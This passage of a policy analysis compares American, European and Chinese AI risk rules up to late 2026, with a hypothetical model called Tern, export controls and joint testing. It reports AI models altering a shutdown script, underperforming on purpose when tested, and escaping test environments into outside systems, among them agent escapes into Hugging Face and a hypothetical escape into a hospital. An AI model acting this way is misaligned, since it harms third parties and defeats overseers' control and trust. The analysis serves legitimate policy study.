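Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases but would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5, which is middling. Siddiqui and colleagues relied instead on discussion and on an editor who checked samples. That is a reasonable way to read policy documents, but it doesn't show how often a different pair of readers would have written "moderate" where these two wrote "strong". The grades also depend on how broad the categories are. The researchers would probably have given weapons and persuasion different grades if they had graded them separately.

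A bigger problem is that different kinds of organizations wrote the two sets of documents. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (48%) but 22 of the 189 American ones (12%). The American executive branch wrote 161 of the American passages (85%), while the Chinese state and Communist Party together wrote 82 of the Chinese ones (34%). The study therefore largely compares Chinese companies with the American government. If an American document emphasizes national security more than a Chinese one, the reason may be that officials wrote the American document and a cloud-computing business wrote the Chinese one.

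Many of the American passages also come from the Biden order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. This weakens some findings more than others. The finding on dangerous capabilities relies heavily on the order, but the findings on reliability and transparency rely mainly on NIST's 2023 risk management framework, which remained in place after the order was rescinded.

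Finally, official documents may not reflect what their writers believe, since a company may write what its regulator wants to read and a regulator may borrow a phrase that is fashionable abroad. Wasil and Durgin's collection shows that some people hold these fears and express them outside official documents. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Don Beyer, an American congressman, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention. However, the collection is not a survey of experts or the public.

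### The American list since 2025

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, its replacement for Biden's AI policy, in July 2025. The plan begins with a race for "global dominance" and sets out its proposals under 30 headings. "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" comes first, while the evaluation of national security risks in frontier models is 29th and biosecurity is 30th. The order may not be a ranking, since the last two headings belong to the part on international affairs, which comes last. Still, the plan is mainly about winning the race, and readers have to pick out the risks from its proposals.

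The AI Action Plan's section on frontier models warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (quoted in Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* identifies these risks as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It concludes that the administration was worried about several AI safety issues, even though it avoided the phrase, but that most of the administration's proposals were guidance, standards and voluntary tests.

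Loss of control is less obvious in the American list. One of its headings is a promise to invest in "interpretability, control, and robustness", meaning research into why models behave as they do and how to keep them working as intended. ARI, an American advocacy group, explains that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead the work, and argues that unpredictable AI is unacceptable in defence and intelligence. This approach treats control as an engineering problem for the people who use AI. That problem would include a model that resists its own developer, but the heading does not single out this case.

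The plan also changes what counts as bias. According to the text in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the risk management framework. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework never specifically mentioned misinformation. The deletions don't affect reliability or transparency, so the strongest overlap with China has probably survived, but the moderate overlap on bias has probably shrunk because the administration is now most concerned about ideological bias.

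Under the same heading, the plan calls for CAISI, the government's testing centre, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Chinese rules require developers to prevent content that threatens the socialist system. A Chinese company could therefore fail the American test by obeying Chinese law, and dialogue about definitions will not turn this conflict into a shared risk.

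The order and memorandum of June 2026 kept the emphasis on national security. Xiao lists their main concerns as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use. The broader aim has not changed either. After the name change in September, the White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* described a race for global dominance in super intelligence.

### The Chinese list since 2025

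China's nearest equivalent is a series of non-binding documents that TC260 has published each September since 2024, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2025 edition, Framework 2.0, covers nearly 30 risks in three classes. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the classes as flaws in AI itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. TC260 also introduced five levels of severity, from low to "extremely serious".

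This edition discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights a passage on terrorists using AI to get knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A year earlier, TC260 had mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft standard and then removed them. TC260's new interest in who might use the knowledge was closer to the American approach. But one of its remedies was to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which still treats the content itself as the danger.

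TC260 also used "loss of control" in two senses. In the passage on weapons, it meant that dangerous knowledge might spread beyond the people allowed to have it. Elsewhere it meant that humans might lose control of an AI system, for which TC260 recommended circuit breakers and a "one-click" control for extreme situations. Counting uses of the phrase in the English version would therefore overstate how much of the document concerned runaway AI.

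Sheehan and Singer considered the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open models, which anyone can download and alter. TC260 warned that such models would help criminals train "malicious models", but it proposed little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. It also expected demand for traditional labour to fall significantly. The American plan, by contrast, predicts that AI will complement workers, not replace them.

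Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, nine days before Xi arrived in Washington. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it. The framework's main new subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes from an interview in which Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told China Central Television that an agent's actions in a computer can directly affect the physical world.

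TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an entry on models that depart from expected behaviour. Such a model might take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. One model altered a shutdown script to continue its task, and another did worse on purpose once it detected that it was in a test. Models also broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the Hugging Face incident, though TC260 names no company. In the preface, TC260 says that AI is starting to improve itself and that people should watch whether this will outrun human control.

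In 2024, loss of control was mostly an American topic, but by September 2026 a Chinese regulator's committee had described it in more detail than the 2025 American plan did. If Siddiqui and colleagues repeated their study today, they might well find a stronger overlap on dangerous capabilities, mainly because China has moved towards positions that American laboratories already held.

But a longer description of a risk is weak evidence that the risk has higher priority. Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding rules on AI, while privacy, discrimination and jobs had mattered less, and they doubted that this would change. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were among the first products of Framework 1.0 to take effect. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" but also asks for more work on common principles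 for catastrophic risks.

The frameworks are still worth taking seriously. Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, because TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. China's standards bodies also tend to turn guidance into binding standards faster than American ones. Wen expects regulators to use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise products.

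### Europe's four systemic risks

The EU's list is the shortest. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that helps developers meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the same four and commits the company to look for others. The framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

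The Code's short list understates the range of risks that Europe regulates, because other European laws deal with privacy, discrimination and faulty products. The four risks also come from the Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, whereas TC260 tries to cover everything from hallucinations to robots that injure people.

| | United States | European Union | China |
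|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | Named in 2025 and stressed again in June 2026 | One of the four | A separate category in 2026 |
| **Weapons** | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive | One of the four, without explosives | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles |
| **Loss of control** | A research topic | One of the four | Emergency controls in 2025; detailed examples in 2026 |
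| **Manipulation and content** | Ideological bias; fake evidence in court | Harmful manipulation, one of the four | Illegal content, especially political |
| **Jobs** | Mainly a matter of training | Outside the four | Falling demand for labour |
| **The rival power** | Propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Outside the four | Foreign export controls |

Each government is worried about something that the other does deliberately. In the last row, TC260 lists among the flaws in AI's own supply chain "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips and software. It does not name the United States but clearly means it. The two countries are also suspicious of each other's AI products. Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese government database recorded what it called a backdoor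 in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

### Cyberattack on all three lists

Cyberattacks appear on every list, which makes them the obvious candidate for a shared priority. For example, a model could find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write a program to exploit it.

American officials would want to know how capable the model is and who has it. CAISI and Britain measured this kind of ability in their joint test of Kimi K3. The 2025 plan also has headings for protecting critical infrastructure and responding to AI incidents, so the American list covers defence as well as attack.

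Under the European Code, a developer's nationality is irrelevant. A model belongs in the cyber category if it would make large attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. American and Chinese companies would have to answer the same question about the hospital software.

TC260 divides the risk into three parts. The first is that attackers can now give instructions in ordinary language and leave the technical work to AI. This is close to the American and European view, and to that of the Chinese and Western scientists who met in London in April 2026. They signed a warning that groups with little technical skill could, within a year, acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

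Another entry covers attacks that nobody intends, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules and attacks a computer system because that helps it finish, possibly causing widespread damage without warning. European officials would probably call this loss of control, and American officials might call it a failed test. OpenAI's escaped agents could therefore count as a cyber incident in China and as something else in the EU, so a joint tally of "cyber incidents" would first need an agreed definition.

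In the remaining entry, on defence, TC260 warns that traditional protections will fail against attacks that adapt, and that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security between countries. The United States had the best models in 2026, so for Beijing the American lead is part of the danger. Bessent described the same lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments could agree that criminals should not have such tools and still disagree about whether the world would be safer if China caught up.

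## One frontier model under American, European and Chinese rules

All three lists include cyberattacks, but a company that builds a model capable of them has very different legal duties in each place. Suppose Halden, an imaginary San Francisco developer with annual sales of €20 billion, is about to train a model called Tern and hopes to offer it to the public in the United States, the EU and China. The Chinese launch is the least realistic part, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. In practice, Chinese law applies mainly to Chinese developers, who go through the same steps as Halden would.

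### Training

Halden's first duty to notify a government is in Brussels. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it learns from. Tern has 500 billion parameters and will learn from 40 trillion tokens, so

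$$C \approx 6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

which is 12 times the threshold. Halden must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that Tern will cross it. Halden may argue that Tern is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and guidance from the European Commission counts a model's autonomy and its use of tools among the deciding factors.

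Halden must then evaluate Tern, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice explains how. Most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not (Euronews, 2026). The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to ask other companies for more information (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

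In the United States, no federal statute requires Halden to disclose the training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump rescinded it. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the same threshold and has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Halden must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A model half Tern's size, trained on the same data, would not be covered by California's law but would still be covered by Europe's.

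China requires no filing at this stage. Its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that has not reached the public. But Halden needs to think about its training data now, because Chinese officials will ask about it later. A standard that TC260 wrote in 2024, now a national standard, requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the data, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable.

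### Before release

Of the three, China's rules come closest to requiring a licence. Tern could influence public opinion, so Halden must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, through its provincial office. Under the TC260 standard, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Tern must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

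Officials call this procedure filing, not licensing, but a developer cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot without it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products people may use and what those products may say. That description seems fair, but the veto has little to do with frontier risk. The standard lists 31 risks for testers to check, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, but none of them is a model's ability to attack computers or escape its developer's control. Framework 3.0 covers both, but it is not binding. China has no counterpart to the 10²⁵ threshold, and its binding rules treat Tern much like any other chatbot.

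In Europe, Halden can release and sell Tern without anyone's approval. If it has signed the Code, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. The EU relies on officials' powers to act after the release.

In the United States, Halden can choose whether to show Tern to the federal government. Under the order that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Halden may ask officials whether Tern counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of the model's ability to attack computer systems. If Tern qualifies, Halden can give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other "trusted partners" that the government helps to choose, such as operators of critical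 infrastructure.

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, and there is no penalty for declining to take part. It also sets the threshold by cyber ability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would apparently not be covered.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that relying on the word "voluntary" could be dangerous for a developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting down both models for everyone. The government acted after a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around the safeguards,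 according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The legal basis was shaky. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department had said that potential access to something that does not exist yet, such as a future answer from a model, is not a release. A Biden-era rule would have put model parameter files on the control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, calls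 the controls "unprecedented". Even so, few companies would test their legality in court, since a wilful breach of export controls can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it did not believe such limited access "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that stay out of it. The centre is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a licensing regime in practice.

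That description is fair for those few weeks, but it is harder to say whether it still holds in December, because the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who may read it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.

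If officials had good reason to think that people could use Fable for serious attacks, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. Even Conner's article accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also sees some value in the order, because it starts work on a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

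Nobody outside government can tell whether safety was the reason. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. If there had been a published threshold, people could have checked whether Fable and rival models crossed it. Without one, Halden's lawyers would probably advise it to volunteer.

### State laws and Washington's attempts to override them

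California requires Halden to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases Tern, and to say how far outsiders took part in them, but it does not require a government review. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

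The Trump administration has tried several ways to stop such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order to penalise or pre-empt state rules that he considered burdensome, partly because they formed a "patchwork". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step. The White House then proposed a national framework for Congress to enact, but Mythos and Fable led it to reconsider its hands-off approach, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

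The law firm Pillsbury reports that by June 2026 members of both parties had published a draft bill that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The lawsuit concerns Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, so a victory would not remove California's rules on frontier models. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Halden has to comply with California's rules until Congress or a court acts.

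### After release

Once Tern is on sale in Europe, the AI Office can use the powers it gained on 2 August 2026 to demand documents. If those are not enough, it can examine the model itself, including its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require Halden to fix the problem, restrict sales, or withdraw the model. Halden can also offer commitments, and the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission's paper *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as its preferred first tool, so most disputes will probably never reach these stages.

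The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Halden that is €600 million. Article 101 of the Act also sets 3% for withholding information or access, not the 1% that Christoph gives.

European and Chinese labelling duties are similar. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's data. The EU's rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and developers must mark generated content so that software can detect it. The two governments fear different uses of fake content, but Halden could use much of the same code to comply with both sets of rules.

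| | Before release | Power to stop Tern | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal)** | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No general power, but export controls worked in June 2026 | None for staying out; 20 years in prison for wilfully breaking export controls |
| **California** | A public framework and report | None in SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| **European Union** | Notice during training; a risk report under the Code | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
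| **China** | Security assessment and filing | Refusal of the filing, or suspension | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan (about €1.2 million) for the gravest cybersecurity breaches |

### A serious incident

Three months after the launch, Halden is testing an improved version of Tern internally when the model gets out of the test environment and into the computers of a hospital in Lyon. The hospital loses access to its appointment records for a weekend, but nobody is hurt.

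Under the European Code, Halden should send an initial report to the AI Office within five days, the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights or property.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. California's definition of loss of control requires death or injury, so Halden would probably have to report the Lyon incident only if Tern had deceived the company's own monitors in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The June order directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional intrusion, so it applies much more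 clearly to a criminal gang than to a company whose model escaped by accident.

If the hospital had been in Chengdu, the deadline would have been much shorter. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These rules cover networks rather than AI, and the hospital might have to report before Halden knew anything was wrong. The same escape might therefore have to be reported within four hours, within five days or not at all, depending on where the model ended up and which definition applied.

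### The escaped agents and the research exemption

The Lyon case resembles the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems, which the company disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic said a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act about the Hugging Face intrusion.

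The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the escapes. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who include American and Chinese nationals, held a special meeting on loss of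 control, according to the European Commission.

By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

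Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. The companies could argue that the law exists to protect people from products, and that developers held accountable to EU regulators for every failed test will run fewer tests. That would be bad, because testing helps developers find dangerous abilities before customers do.

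The Commission could reply that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an agent going where nobody meant to send it. The Commission could also argue that the test did not come before the model's release. The Next Web reported that one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, and the argument would hold for that model if people in Europe could already buy it.

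The best reply is in Article 55, which makes developers assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That word would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. On this reading, the Commission would be asking whether a company that already sells powerful models in Europe had a sound system for assessing risk, and using the escape as evidence, rather than punishing a failed test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg much the same, according to Stanciuc. The argument is weaker for a company with nothing yet on the European market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had warned a year earlier that the exceptions often don't fit the way AI researchers work.

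OpenAI might also object that it disclosed the intrusion in July 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone. Its duties under the Act had applied since August 2025, but a fine for conduct in July would invite an appeal. The Commission could more safely penalise a failure to answer its questions now, or negotiate binding commitments about future tests.

Whoever is right, a decision will probably take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its case against X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. The AI Office also has fewer people for the job. In the spring of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

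### The politics behind the three systems

The European Union regulates products because its founding treaties give it the strongest powers in that area. A single law for all 27 members spares companies from 27 national ones, which appeals even to politicians who dislike regulation. American companies built nearly all the frontier models that Europeans use, so the cost of strict rules for those models falls mostly on foreigners, while rules for ordinary business fall on European companies with voters and lobbyists behind them. This may help explain why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, to December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026) but kept the August 2026 date for frontier models. Another explanation is that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready.

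Dependence on American models also limits how strictly Brussels can regulate them. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, delivered in July, said that models with high cyber capabilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. Those aims conflict when the Commission considers withdrawing a model. A European hospital that uses Fable to find flaws in its software would be less safe without the model, at least until the hospital found a substitute.

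Two conflicting fears shape American policy. One is that rules will help China. On 21 May Trump refused to sign an earlier version of the June order, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS. The rejected draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The refusal reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The other fear is of a cyberattack carried out with an American model, which Mythos had made much easier to imagine.

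Congress could settle the conflict between these fears with a law. Until it does, officials alarmed by a model have to use the powers they already have. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop a permit system with no basis in statute. This helps explain why the June order is so mild and the action against Anthropic ten days later was so severe. The government had no lawful way to order a routine review but could at least claim an emergency power. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the outcome a "shadow AI policy".

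China's AI rules grew out of its control of the internet. The Cyberspace Administration already had a registry for recommendation algorithms and long experience of policing online speech, so it applied the same system to generative AI. The Communist Party worried mainly about what a chatbot might tell millions of people. It also wants factories and hospitals to adopt AI quickly, which is a reason to inspect services offered to the public and leave research alone. China has no written duty on frontier models, but officials can still constrain developers by summoning their managers and making requests that they would be unwise to refuse. American officials can do this too, as Anthropic and OpenAI discovered in June.

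### What fragmentation costs

Duplicated work is the most common complaint. Halden must prepare a framework and a risk report for California, another of each for the EU, and a Chinese filing with its own sets of questions. It may also face a month of classified tests. Halden could use the same text for much of the Californian and European material, but it would have to prepare the Chinese material separately.

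The cost matters more to small companies. If complying with each of the three systems costs €3 million a year in staff and lawyers, Halden spends less than 0.05% of its sales on all three, while a developer with sales of €30 million would spend 30%. These figures are invented. California exempts small developers from its heaviest duties, but the EU's threshold depends on computing power, not income. The scarcest resource may be engineers who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and reformatting results takes time they could spend looking for flaws.

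Fragmentation can also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Suppose that telling California about the Lyon escape raises the chance of the maximum European fine by 5 percentage points. The expected cost to Halden is 5% of €600 million, or €30 million, while the Californian penalty for staying silent is at most $1 million. A purely selfish Halden would say nothing. In practice, the hospital would probably notice the escape, as Hugging Face did, and a cover-up would make matters worse. The temptation to stay silent is therefore strongest when nobody outside the company saw the escape, and those are the escapes other developers could learn the most from.

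A single world regulator with large fines would also tempt Halden to hide an escape, so fragmentation is only part of the cause. Fragmentation adds to the problem because reporting to one government does not protect Halden from the others. California could promise not to punish honest reports, but the EU could still punish the company. The EU's confidential channel for whistleblowers and California's legal protection for them reduce the problem somewhat, because managers can no longer be sure that an escape will stay secret.

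American and European rules may come into direct conflict, which would be the worst kind of fragmentation. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's test results, but the American tests are classified. Conner notes that outsiders don't know whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Halden may have to either break a promise to the US government or face an EU fine.

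No frontier laboratory has moved to escape the AI Act, so regulatory arbitrage has so far mostly meant delaying European launches. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU months after its American launch in 2023, and Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024. A company can also keep its best model for its own use. If the research exemption is as wide as some lawyers think, European officials would then see the least of the strongest models.

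Open models leave a different gap. A Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download does not face the 30-day review in Washington, and China's filing rules concern services offered to the public in China. The EU's duties do apply to open models with systemic risk, but officials cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Arvia and Belmark have the same problem, except that none of the three real governments has closed the gap at home.

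### What fragmentation protects

The usual defence of regulatory fragmentation is that governments can try different rules and copy what works. New York's decision to follow California is a modest example. Among the three large powers, the United States has voluntary reviews before release, Europe has strong powers after release, and China requires a filing before release. Others can learn from these approaches only if the results are public. The American framework is secret, and the Chinese authorities publish lists of the services that passed but not their test results. Europe may be the only one of the three whose record outsiders can judge.

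A better argument is that one government can act when another won't or can't. In 2025 Washington was dismantling its rules while California and the EU were completing theirs. After the escapes, the Commission could compel answers about events in American laboratories. Whether or not Fable was dangerous enough to justify it, the Commerce Department acted against the model in June 2026, seven weeks before the EU's power to withdraw models took effect. Until then, only the US government could take a dangerous model away from European users.

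The value of such a backstop depends on how independent the regulators are. Imagine that each of three regulators has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time:

$$0.4^3 = 0.064$$

Now suppose that all of them rely on the developer's own tests, which overlook the flaw 20% of the time, and that each regulator otherwise has a 25% chance of missing it. Each still misses 40% of flaws overall, but the chance that all three do is

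$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^3 \approx 0.21$$

Having three regulators read the same report is much less than three times as useful as having one read it. This is a reason to prefer systems that let officials examine a model themselves, as the AI Office and the American agencies can, over more laws requiring Halden to describe its own tests.

Fragmentation may also spread the strictest rule. A company that cannot cheaply make separate products will build one that meets the rules of the strictest large market, which Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect. The effect is strongest for features that are hard to vary by country. Halden trains Tern once, so if European law leads it to protect the model from theft or remove a dangerous ability, Americans benefit too. The effect is weaker for labels and content filters, which are easy to switch on in one country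 and off in another. This is fortunate, because China's content rules are in their own way the strictest of all, and few people outside China would want them to spread.

The US government accidentally produced a similar effect in June, when an order about foreigners cut off American users' access to Fable too. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) considers what such controls mean for other countries that depend on American models. A country that saw Fable withdrawn overnight has a new reason to want its own model, or a Chinese one that nobody can switch off. The strictest rule can therefore push users towards models that no government has much control over.

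Separate enforcement powers seem easier to justify than separate paperwork. If California, New York and the EU accepted the same incident form, with the same definitions and deadline, Halden would save time and each government could still investigate and punish as it chose. California's law already lets the state accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. But a common form would help little until governments decided whether it should cover an escape during testing that hurts nobody.

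## Joint testing and shared safety research

Governments with different laws can still test AI models together because the results aren't binding. Nine countries and the EU have done so since 2024. Although they are allies or close partners and mostly used models that anyone can download, the same test often gave them different results. The United States and China have not announced a joint test with each other.

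### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU (NIST fact sheet, 2024). The American institute was the first chair. The members agreed to work together on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information more widely.

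Governments and charities also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated images, sound and text. The American government promised $3.8 million of this through USAID, its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the next year.

In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten founding members still belonged when the Network met in Seoul in 2026, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows.

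### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, three sets of public questions. Two of the sets were already too easy for good models, but Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test together.

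On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in steps. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read one another's logs and traced the gap to two settings. One controlled how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text. The other limited how much the model could write, so the model got no credit if it reached the limit before stating its answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%.

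The second set, SQuAD2.0, tests reading. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should recognise this instead of inventing one. The score combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that belong in the right answer, with recall *R*, the share of the right answer that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Institute | Examples shown | Instructions | Score |
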